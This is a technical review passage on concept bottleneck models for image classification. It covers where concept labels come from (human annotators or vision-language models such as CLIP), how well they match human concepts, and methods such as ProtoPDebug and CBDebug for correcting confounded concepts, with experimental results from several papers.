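A label predictor can learn a shortcut even when the extractor detects every concept perfectly. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes tests on images of waterbirds and landbirds, with concepts that included background features. Water was correlated with waterbirds in the training data, so a model that detected water correctly could still misclassify a landbird in front of a lake. Retraining a linear CBM on only the bird concepts raised its accuracy on the hardest groups of images by about 13 percentage points. The gain came from choosing which concepts the label predictor could use, and concept labels alone do not determine that choice.

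New conditions can also include things that the concept list does not cover. In another test by Skirzyński and colleagues, models sorted pictures of imaginary robots into two types, which depended partly on whether the robots' feet were pointy or flat. Only six of the ten foot shapes appeared in training. One CBM had a concept for each of those six shapes, and another had the general concept of pointy or flat feet.

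| Concept for feet | Familiar foot shapes | New foot shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy or flat | 93% | 91% |
| Six specific shapes | 92% | 77% |

These accuracies are for models with every concept corrected, so the extractor cannot have caused the difference. For a new shape, the correct value of all six specific concepts is "absent", so the label predictor cannot tell whether the foot is pointy, and more accurate labels for the six shapes would not help. Three other designs that let information bypass their concepts did not solve the problem either. A CEM's internal numbers contained the general shape of the new feet, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could not reliably use.

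Experts can also restrict the label predictor directly. KnoBo, for example, penalises weights whose sign disagrees with medical knowledge, as judged by a language model. This can guard against a misleading relationship in the training data, but only if the rule is right. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a plausible but wrong rule, that having knees could not count against one type of robot. The rule raised accuracy at first because it made the model ignore knees, which the extractor could not detect. But correcting all the concepts then added only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, compared with about 8 without the rule, because the model no longer used the concept that most needed correction.

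## Who should supply the concept labels, and can a model do it?

Few datasets come with human concept labels, because labelling takes a lot of work. The workers who labelled CUB made about 3.7 million judgements, 312 for each photograph. Researchers who can't collect that many can borrow labels from another dataset, ask people for a small number of labels, or have a model produce them.

### What comes with a label

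Anyone who trains on stored labels accepts other people's list of concepts, their understanding of each word, and the images they happened to label.

The concept list may be too short for the task. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that California gulls and Western gulls have very similar labels in CUB, so a model that detected every attribute correctly would still struggle to tell them apart. The list may also include things that no photograph shows. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a dataset with 85 expert-defined concepts, has a label for "smelly", which a model can score correctly only by recognising the animal.

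Familiar concept names can also mislead users. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) uses 39 human-labelled concepts from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. These concepts include "young", "attractive" and "big nose". A user who takes "young" to mean under 18 could train a detector that matches the labels almost perfectly and still misread its scores, because the labels record whom the annotators considered young. Testing would not reveal the misunderstanding, since the test labels come from the same annotators.

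The choice of images matters even when everyone agrees on the words. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the answers of the same network, which names the type of scene in a photograph. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road".

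Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the directions in the network's internal space that best separated images with a concept from images without it. For each of 32 concepts, they found one direction using Pascal and another using ADE20k. The average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet each direction detected its concept well on its own collection, with average AUCs of about 0.9. The word for a concept therefore does not determine by itself what a detector computes. The low similarity does not prove that the two detectors would disagree about a new photograph, because many directions can separate the same images in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because the collections do. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

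### Concepts that are too hard or too many

An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" suggests that the network recognised the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this because many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They compared concepts and classes using average precision, adjusted for how common each one is, with a maximum of 100%. For CUB, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five main concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

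The comparison is biased towards the classes, because the class scores came from a network trained to recognise classes, while each concept score came from only a linear detector on general-purpose features. But if a toilet is harder to recognise than a bathroom, a network may well infer the toilet from the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer.

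A study with 125 online workers tested how many concepts people can handle. Some participants saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones present in each photograph. Their choices determined which of four classes the explanation favoured. Others saw example images instead and used them to guess the model's answer.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
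|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit more on what participants preferred than on how well they performed. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Their prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. Still, people who miss over 40% of the concepts in a picture will also make poor annotators, so a long list makes the labels less accurate as well as more expensive.

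### How a model replaces the annotator

The label-free CBM, which dates from 2023, does not need a person to label concepts at all. It uses a vision-language model, usually CLIP, which converts images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. The method has five steps:

1. A language model receives the names of the classes and lists features that would help to recognise each one, such as "a long, curved beak". Software filters the list.
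2. CLIP computes an embedding E_I(xᵢ) for each training image and E_T(tⱼ) for each concept phrase.
3. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings, cos(E_I(xᵢ), E_T(tⱼ)), replaces the human label for concept j in image i.
4. A linear layer on top of a fixed image network learns to reproduce these similarities. The method drops concepts that the layer fails to learn.
5. A linear label predictor learns to compute the answer from the concept scores, using as few concepts as possible.

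Other designs change the third step. One uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a written description, to produce yes-or-no labels and a box around each concept.

Language models can propose unsuitable concepts. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a loud, harsh cry" in published concept lists for CUB, even after filtering. A photograph cannot show a cry, but CLIP still returns a similarity score for the phrase. The lists are also long. The three methods the study examined used 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts for CUB.

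### Do these concepts match human ones?

Debole and colleagues gave every method the same human-made list of concepts so that they could study the labelling separately from the choice of concepts. They first compared three models' labels with human labels. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of a model's labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of the human labels that the model reproduced.

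| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The worst results were on Shapes3D, although its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that its computer-generated scenes are unlike the images in the models' training data. The results on CUB look much better, but the prompt for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, included the name of the species. The usual CUB labels are the same for every image of a species, so a model could match them from general knowledge of the species without checking the picture.

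The researchers then trained CBMs on each kind of label. The table shows the F1 score for the answers and the AUC for the concepts.

| Source of labels | Shapes3D: answers | Shapes3D: concepts | CelebA: answers | CelebA: concepts | CUB: answers | CUB: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
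| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Several of the concept AUCs are well below 0.5, the usual value for guessing, so the AUCs are useful only for comparisons within the table. On all three datasets, the label-free CBM answered about as well as the CBM with human labels, or better, but its concepts were far worse. Good labels helped, since Grounding DINO produced the best labels for CUB and the best concepts of any method without human labels. Debole and colleagues did not test larger labelling models, which might do better but cost more to run.

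### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

A label-free CBM can predict well with poor concepts because its concept layer and label predictor are both linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).

Here f(x) is the list of features from the fixed image network, W_c holds the weights that produce the concept scores, and W_f holds the label predictor's weights. With enough concepts, their product W can equal any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When the researchers replaced the concepts with terms from Roman law, and then with random strings such as "yeoxs", accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object stayed above 85% in both cases.

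Adding a non-linear step to the concept extractor made task accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. Irrelevant concepts then reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Task accuracy is therefore a better test of whether the concepts suit the task, but the model may still detect relevant concepts badly.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a test that developers can run before training. It computes the entropy of the 100 highest concept scores for each image, which is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 score equally. On the same 100 kinds of object, relevant concepts had an average entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB the gap was much smaller (4.31 for the human-made attributes and 4.49 for Roman law), so the test may be less useful for classes that look alike.

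### Concepts borrowed from another dataset

A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer can learn its concepts from a different dataset with human labels or from a vision-language model. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested both sources on artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which every true concept is known.

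The experiment compared two ways of computing the answer from the concept scores: an ordinary label predictor trained on the scores, and a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right. Guessing would be correct about 3% of the time.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
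| True labels, images with several objects | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost always right because it adapted to whatever the scores contained. The fixed rule shows how often someone would be right if they took the concept names literally. The concept detectors that learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on other patterns, but their scores for the new images supported the right answer only 21% of the time. Grounding DINO's labels gave a concept accuracy of 85%, yet the fixed rule did little better than guessing. The labelling model had trouble recognising concepts that were present, and a rule that needs the right colour, shape and texture fails if any of them is missing.

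Before borrowing labels, a developer can estimate how different the two sets of images are by training a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier guesses at random and 2 when it makes no mistakes. Across pairs of the artificial datasets, the correlation between this distance and the error of the borrowed concepts was more than 0.9. The test needs no concept labels for the new images. However, it assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets, so it would not detect a disagreement between two groups of annotators about who counts as "young".

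The table also shows that random mistakes in the labels did little harm. Suppose a labelling model makes random mistakes on a quarter of images when asked about boats. It then reports a boat in 75% of the images that have one and 25% of those that do not, so a detector trained on these labels still gives higher scores to images with boats. If the labelling model instead reports a boat whenever it detects water, the detector learns to find water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that mistakes are harmful when they are correlated with the image features the detector uses, as the vision-language models' mistakes were on the artificial images.

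### Correct values that make the answer worse

If a concept score means what its name suggests, replacing it with the true value should usually improve the answer. Park (2026) tested this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using 143 concepts proposed by a language model. The table gives task accuracy after correcting concepts in random order. Park's latent class CBM uses yes-or-no concepts, as a hard CBM does, but correcting one concept also updates related ones.

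| Model | No corrections | 10 concepts corrected | 50 concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Hard CBM | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

The three models were almost equally accurate at first, but only the label-free CBM got worse with corrections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, its accuracy fell less, from 64.8% to 61.2%.

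CLIP produced the yes-or-no labels used as "true" values in this test. The result therefore shows that the model's use of its scores did not fit even the labels of the vision-language model that had supervised it, but not how the model would respond to a person's corrections. One difficulty is that a label-free score is a continuous number with no natural value for "present". A correction has to use a substitute, such as the average score of training images that have the concept, and this erases any other information in the score.

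A second test shows how much other information there can be. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a ship might have the labels for a frog, and retrained each model. On CIFAR-100, the hard and latent class CBMs fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. The label-free CBM scored 65.3%, about the same as with the right labels. Park had to turn off the step that drops concepts the model fails to learn, because it would have dropped all of them. That step would have caught this extreme case, but it may miss concepts that a model learns only approximately.

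### Adding a few human labels

Some researchers use human labels to correct a vision-language model instead of replacing it. Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. For one bird, the highest-scoring concepts included an orange bill, throat, breast, forehead and wing. After the model was trained with some human labels, they included an orange lower body and a black wing.

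The method adds a trainable layer that adjusts CLIP's scores. On images with human labels, one loss trains the layer so that the adjusted scores match the labels. On all images, another loss makes the scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.

| Dataset | Share of human labels used | Concept accuracy: CLIP | Concept accuracy: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
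| CUB (birds) | 30% | 24.4% | 63.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 49.0% | 81.1% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 0.1% | 58.9% | 77.5% |

The method used eight to ten labels per class on every dataset. For CUB, this is 30% of the labels only because each species has about 30 training photographs. The concept accuracies evidently use a stricter measure than the 95% or more reported for other CUB models, since answering "absent" every time would score about 90% on the usual measure. The gains are large, but some may come from predicting what is typical of a class, because the loss that makes images of the same species score alike has much the same effect as class-level labels.

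Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, use human labels differently. They argue that CLIP is often wrong about a particular concept in a particular image, but that its embeddings are a better guide to which images are alike. Their model therefore spreads each human label to similar images, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. The influence of a labelled image with embedding z on a new one with embedding z′ is proportional to

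exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ is a distance learned from the data. The influence is 61% of its maximum at a distance of ρ and about 1% at 3ρ. An image far from every labelled example gets an uncertain score, and the model can use this uncertainty to choose which concepts a person should label next.

On four datasets, this method produced more accurate concepts than models that relied on vision-language models alone, even when people had labelled as little as 1% of the data, which would be about 60 photographs in a training set the size of CUB's. The method still depends on which images CLIP represents as similar. If CLIP places photographs of the same species close together whether or not the legs are visible, a label for "red legs" will spread to birds whose legs are hidden.

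A simpler way to save money is to label only some of the concepts in each image. Park removed human labels from CUB at random and trained several models on the rest. With half the labels missing, task accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.6% for an ordinary CBM and from 72.4% to 70.8% for the latent class CBM. These losses are probably smaller than they would be on other datasets, because CUB's labels are class-level, so images of the same species share them. If one crow image loses its "black wing" label, other crow images still have it, whereas a label for one patient's bone spur isn't repeated on other patients' images.

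### What each source lets a user conclude

A full set of human labels costs the most, but it lets a user measure how often the model's scores match the annotators' judgements on images like the labelled ones. It also contains enough exceptions for harder tests, such as whether a "round" detector works on fruit that is round but not red. The labels can't show whether the annotators used a word the way the user does. If they were assigned to whole classes rather than individual images, they also can't show whether the model found the concept in the image.

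A set of human labels too small to train a concept detector may still be enough to check one. If a user labels 100 random images herself and agrees with the model on 90, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 6 percentage points of 90%. Doing this for 112 concepts takes 11,200 judgements, a small fraction of the millions collected for CUB, and it tests the model against her own understanding of each word. Rare concepts need a more deliberate choice of images, because 100 random photographs will contain only about two examples of a concept that appears in 2% of them.

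With model-made labels alone, a user can conclude that the concept scores help predict the answer, but not that their names are right, because scores named with random strings also help predict it. A stronger vision-language model should make fewer mistakes about which part of a bird is orange, so the results for CLIP and the small version of LLaVA are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Model-made labels are also easier to redefine than stored human ones. A user who means "under 18" by "young" can write that definition into the prompt and relabel the whole dataset with little effort, though she would still need to label some images herself to check whether the model had applied it.

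## How can a wrong concept be found and corrected?

A radiologist who labels some X-rays herself may find that a model's "bone spur" score often differs from her labels, or that the score is right but the grade is still wrong. These two faults need different feedback.

*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes bad concepts from bad use of good concepts. A "leg colour" score that depends on a bird's head is a bad concept, while the pneumonia models that treated asthma as a sign of low risk made bad use of a good one. Earlier correction methods dealt with only one of these faults.

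For any prediction that looks wrong or badly explained, Bontempelli and colleagues recommend checking the concepts first:

1. Look in the model's explanation for a set of good concepts that is enough to determine the right answer.
2. If there is one, correct the weights that the label predictor gives to the concepts.
3. If there is not, correct the concepts.

By their definition, good concepts have a clear meaning, are simple enough to understand and are roughly independent of one another. Good weights rank the concepts by relevance and are close to zero for irrelevant ones.

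The concepts are checked before the weights because nobody can judge a weight without knowing which concept it applies to. This order also saves work when the good concepts are enough for the right answer, because the model can then stop using the bad ones and nobody has to repair them.

A learned concept can be hard to judge, because the images that match it do not show whether it responds to colour, shape or texture. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore suggest also explaining each concept score, for example by measuring how much colour, shape and texture each contribute to it.

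### Telling a model to ignore grey

Stammer and colleagues tested how to correct a network's misuse of concepts. They created CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes divided into three classes. The scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders of various sizes, colours and materials.

| Class | Rule | Confound in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
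| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

The 9,000 training images and 2,250 validation images contain the confounds. In the 2,250 test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber.

A saliency map highlights the cube whether the network uses its shape or its colour, and the same is true of the coloured digits in ColorMNIST. Correcting the map therefore can't specify which of the two the network should use. Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary image network, then trained another with a penalty for any difference between its saliency maps and the outlines of the relevant objects. The second network's maps were more focused on those objects, but its test accuracy was almost the same.

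Their concept-based model can separate the two properties. Its concept extractor divides the scene into objects and scores each one's shape, size, colour, material and position. The label predictor, a small neural network, computes the class from these scores. The researchers explained an answer by estimating how much each score contributed to it, so an explanation could list "large", "grey" and "cube" separately.

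They gave two kinds of feedback on these explanations. The first, positive feedback, listed the attributes the model should use according to the true class rules. Training penalised the squared difference between this list and the model's explanation.

| Model | Validation accuracy (with confounds) | Test accuracy (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, saliency maps corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% |
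| Concept-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Concept-based model, corrected with the class rules | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Correcting the saliency maps worked better on a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, four of them confounded. On this version, it raised the image network's test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, and the class rules raised the test accuracy of the concept-based model from 91.0% to 95.0%.

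The other kind of feedback was negative, a single rule to ignore the colour grey. For this, Stammer and colleagues used the penalty of Ross and colleagues, with concept scores in place of pixels:

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂z_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)².

Here z_nd is concept score d for image n, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives class k. The entry A_nd is 1 for every "grey" score, whichever object it belongs to, and 0 for every other score. The penalty therefore makes the predicted class less sensitive to whether anything is grey. The same rule applies to all 9,000 training images, and nobody has to outline objects in them.

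The rule raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The size of this loss is uncertain because the results varied a lot between the five training runs. Still, the loss shows that a correct rule about one class can reduce accuracy on others, possibly because a model can reduce this kind of penalty by becoming less confident in general.

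The gain from 81.7% to 91.3% is probably more than a real user could achieve, because a program that knew every class rule simulated the feedback. A person who knew all the rules could write the label predictor by hand. Feedback such as "ignore grey" is more realistic because the user has to notice only one mistake.

The concepts were also good from the start, because Stammer and colleagues had trained the extractor with concept labels on the original CLEVR images. This explains part of the model's lead over the image network. When they gave the label predictor the true attributes, the corrected model was almost perfect on the test images, so most of its remaining errors came from the extractor.

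### When a concept changes its number

In that experiment, the "grey" score kept its meaning throughout training because the extractor was fixed. But a part-prototype network learns its concepts from the data, and they can change whenever it is retrained. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that feedback such as "ignore concept 7" then goes out of date. Concept 7 might represent a patch of sky when the user rejects it and a wing after the next round of training.

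The network can also relearn the rejected concept as a different prototype. Suppose half the images of a class contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle, but all of them contain a yellow square that has nothing to do with the class. A network with two prototypes for the class learns the square as prototype 1. If a user forbids prototype 1, the network can learn the square as prototype 2 and still get every training image right.

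Bontempelli and colleagues suggest keeping a memory, M, of the rejected concepts themselves and penalising anything that resembles them:

Σ_{c in M} Σⱼ wⱼ² · κ(c, cⱼ).

Here wⱼ is the weight on the current concept cⱼ, and κ is its similarity to the rejected concept c, from 0 to 1. If a new prototype has a similarity of 0.9 to the yellow square and a weight of 2, it adds 3.6 to the loss, regardless of its index j. A green circle with a similarity of 0.1 and the same weight adds 0.4.

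The result depends on how κ measures similarity. If it counted how often two concepts respond to the same images, "wheel" and "licence plate" would seem nearly identical because both appear on cars. Comparing where in the image they respond would separate them. The paper proposes this loss but does not test it.

A user can also limit the feedback to certain classes. For example, snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf but a good reason to call a scene wintry. Marks left by an X-ray scanner are irrelevant to every diagnosis, so feedback about them can apply to all classes.

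### Correcting a concept that has a clear meaning

Reducing the weight on a bad concept is not enough if the model needs that concept. If the "bone spur" concept responds to the wrong part of the knee, the model has to learn to detect bone spurs properly.

Bontempelli and colleagues observe that a concept score is the output of a neural network, so the methods for correcting a network's answers also work on its concepts. The most direct method is to supply concept labels. Labels alone may not stop the extractor from relying on a confound, so the researchers recommend correcting the concept's explanation too. In the knee example, a radiologist could mark the pixels that are irrelevant to a bone spur, and training could penalise the "bone spur" score for depending on them.

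To outline the evidence for a concept, an annotator must know what the concept is meant to be. She can do this for "leaf" or "wheel", but not for a concept that responds to apparently random patches. In that case, Bontempelli and colleagues see no option except to tell the model to avoid the concept.

### Showing a network what to forget

Bontempelli and colleagues put the idea of a memory into practice in ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting part-prototype networks. It works in rounds:

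1. For each prototype, the program finds the training images that match it most strongly, usually five or ten, and highlights the matching area.
2. A person marks matches that show a confound, such as a patch of sky. She can also mark especially good ones.
3. The program cuts out each marked patch. It adds the confounds to a set of forbidden patches, for one class or for all of them, and the good patches to a set to remember.
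4. The network trains further with two extra losses, and the person inspects the new prototypes. The process ends when she finds no more confounds.

Both losses use the network's own measure of similarity between a prototype p and a patch q:

act(p, q) = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

where d is the distance between their lists of numbers and ε is a very small constant, 10⁻⁸ in the experiments. The similarity is about 18.4 if the two are identical, 4.6 if d² is 0.01, and 0.7 if d² is 1.

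| Loss | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | (1/K) Σ_y max act(p, f) | Pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches |
| Remembering | −(1/K) Σ_y min act(p, r) | Pulls prototypes towards approved patches |

K is the number of classes. For each class y, the forgetting loss takes the closest match between the class's prototypes p and its forbidden patches f. The remembering loss takes the weakest match between a prototype and an approved patch r. Because the similarity drops so quickly with distance, the forgetting loss strongly affects a prototype that nearly copies a forbidden patch and has little effect on the rest.

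#### Patches or pixel masks?

The alternative was IAIA-BL, which Barnett and colleagues had developed for reading mammograms. It requires a mask outlining the relevant region of each annotated image. Training then penalises prototypes of the image's class for responding outside that region, and prototypes of other classes for responding anywhere in the image.

A mask applies to only one image, because the next bird will be in a different place, whereas a forbidden patch applies to every image that contains something similar. If a blue square is irrelevant in one photograph, it is irrelevant in all of them, so one judgement can replace many masks.

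To compare the methods, the researchers took five bird species and added a coloured square to the training images of three. The square had a different colour for each of the three species, and its position was random. The test images had no squares. An ordinary part-prototype network relied on the squares and did badly on the test.

With one forbidden patch for each of the three squares, ProtoPDebug did about as well as a network trained on images without squares. IAIA-BL did no better than the ordinary network when it had three masks. More masks helped, but even with a mask for every training image it did not match the network trained on images without squares. The researchers had chosen the strength of its penalty by its results on the test images, which should have favoured IAIA-BL.

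The squares suited ProtoPDebug because each confound looked the same in every image and the researchers knew about it in advance. Masks have an advantage when nobody knows the confounds, because an outline of the bird excludes the whole background, including parts the network has not yet learned to use. ProtoPDebug forbids only what someone has already seen, and in this test it sometimes learned to use water, which nobody had forbidden.

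#### Branches, sky and sea

A harder test used confounds that were already in the photographs. The researchers chose the 20 species whose backgrounds misled the network most, and corrected the network on the five worst affected. It had learned to recognise some of these five by branches and another by the sky.

Average F1 on the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The researchers later repeated the test with laypeople recruited online, and the 2023 version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* reports an increase from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 rose by 0.26 for two species but by only 0.01 for another. The average share of the prototypes' strongest response that fell on the bird also rose, from about 72% to 90%.

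The participants needed no knowledge of birds, because they only had to decide whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or just background. A new group of ten people did this in each round, and a patch counted as a confound if at least 80% of them said it showed background. Participants agreed 96% of the time and took about six seconds per image.

| Round | Patches shown | Judged to be background |
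|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 19 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 |
| 3 | 78 | 3 |

Ten people judged 249 patches, and the whole process took about four hours of human work. Most of the confounds did not return after the first correction, but new ones appeared that a single round of feedback would have missed. For example, one species' prototype moved to the sea, which also appeared with that species in the training images.

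#### Chest X-rays

The third test was to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that networks trained on these images relied on marks and other traces of how the images were made. The training set had 250 positive images and 7,390 negative ones, and the test images came from other collections. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and marked only obvious confounds, such as areas outside the body.

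Correction raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54. The original network had labelled far too many patients as positive, and the corrected network's answers were more balanced. But 0.54 is still poor. Calling every test image positive would give an F1 of 0.51 for the positive class, and random guessing would give about 0.49 if F1 is averaged over both classes. The correction removed visible confounds but did not produce a useful diagnostic model. The researchers suggest that a domain expert could improve it by marking which parts of the lungs matter.

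The remembering loss was important here because confounds were nearly everywhere, and training the network on what to avoid was not enough. When the researchers reran the last two rounds without this loss, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth.

### Why deleting the concept may not be enough

A simpler correction is to switch off a bad concept by setting its weights to zero. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) applied this to PIP-Nets, a type of part-prototype network, that detect broken bones and skin cancer. The paper reports that people could easily spot problems, such as text in an X-ray, and could correct the networks' reasoning by disabling unwanted prototypes.

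Deletion works only if the remaining concepts are good enough. In the test with coloured squares, both prototypes for one species had learned the same square, so deleting them would have left nothing to recognise that species by. The researchers then added a loss that made a species' prototypes differ from each other, but one prototype still learned the square and the other learned nothing useful. A strong confound is enough to classify the training images correctly, so training does little to make the network learn anything else.

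*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) adds that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information as the removed one. The paper's method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. After a user chooses which concepts to remove, the method has three steps.

1. **Label.** The original model scores every training image for each rejected concept. If the user rejected "lake", each image now has a "lake" score.
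2. **Reweight.** The program gives each image a weight that makes the rejected concepts independent of the answer.
3. **Augment.** The program adds material from rejected concepts to the images that fit the confound best, without changing their labels. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on a lake.

To find the weights, the program copies the data and shuffles the answers in the copy. A classifier then estimates the probability η that an image's answer and concept scores came from the shuffled copy, and the image's weight is η / (1 − η).

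Suppose half the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 90% of each are on the matching background.

| Image | Share in training | Share after shuffling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 25% | 5 |

With these weights, each kind of image counts equally, and the background no longer helps to predict the bird. But training relies heavily on a few images with large weights, which can make it unstable. Augmentation reduces this problem by creating more images in which the background and the bird do not match.

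#### Six people and two kinds of model

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six graduate students in computer science, who marked the concepts they considered misleading. The models had been trained to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and pets as cats or dogs, where the confound was whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. The students judged PIP-Net's 100 to 200 concepts from image patches. They judged the 10 to 30 concepts of the other model, a post-hoc CBM based on CLIP, by name.

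The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is whichever combination of animal and background the model classified least accurately.

| Correction | PIP-Net: birds | PIP-Net: cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM: birds | Post-hoc CBM: cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
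| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because it had so few other concepts to rely on. CBDebug gave the best results of the methods in the table. For the post-hoc CBM on birds, though, the standard deviation between sessions was 16 percentage points, and reweighting alone did slightly better, at 55.6%.

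ProtoPDebug made no improvement here, which suggests that its benefits may not carry over to other networks. This does not invalidate its earlier results, which came from a different network and from the species with the most misleading backgrounds.

After ordinary retraining, models often relied on the same confound through different concepts. The original post-hoc CBM recognised waterbirds partly by "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and landbirds by "forest" and "tree". When such concepts were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, it used "water" and "bamboo" instead. After CBDebug, its main concepts all described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange wings".

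The new names are some evidence that the model relies less on the background, but CLIP's score for "orange wings" may not depend on the wings. The higher accuracy on the worst-performing group is better evidence.

#### Can a language model give the feedback?

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, judge the post-hoc CBM's concepts by their names. With its feedback, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 25.8% to 58.3%, at least as large a gain as with the students' feedback. On a hair-colour task confounded by gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin images with seven known confounds, AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, still close to guessing.

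The language model was prompted to look for concepts that are not physical attributes of the object and that may accompany the answer only because of biased data. This works well for lakes and forests. It would be less useful for the asthma rule, because asthma is a medically relevant attribute of the patient. Deciding whether to keep or remove the concept cannot correct a weight with the wrong sign.

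### Correcting one answer or the whole model

CBMs were designed to be corrected by intervention, which changes a concept score for one image, whereas retraining changes how the model treats all images.

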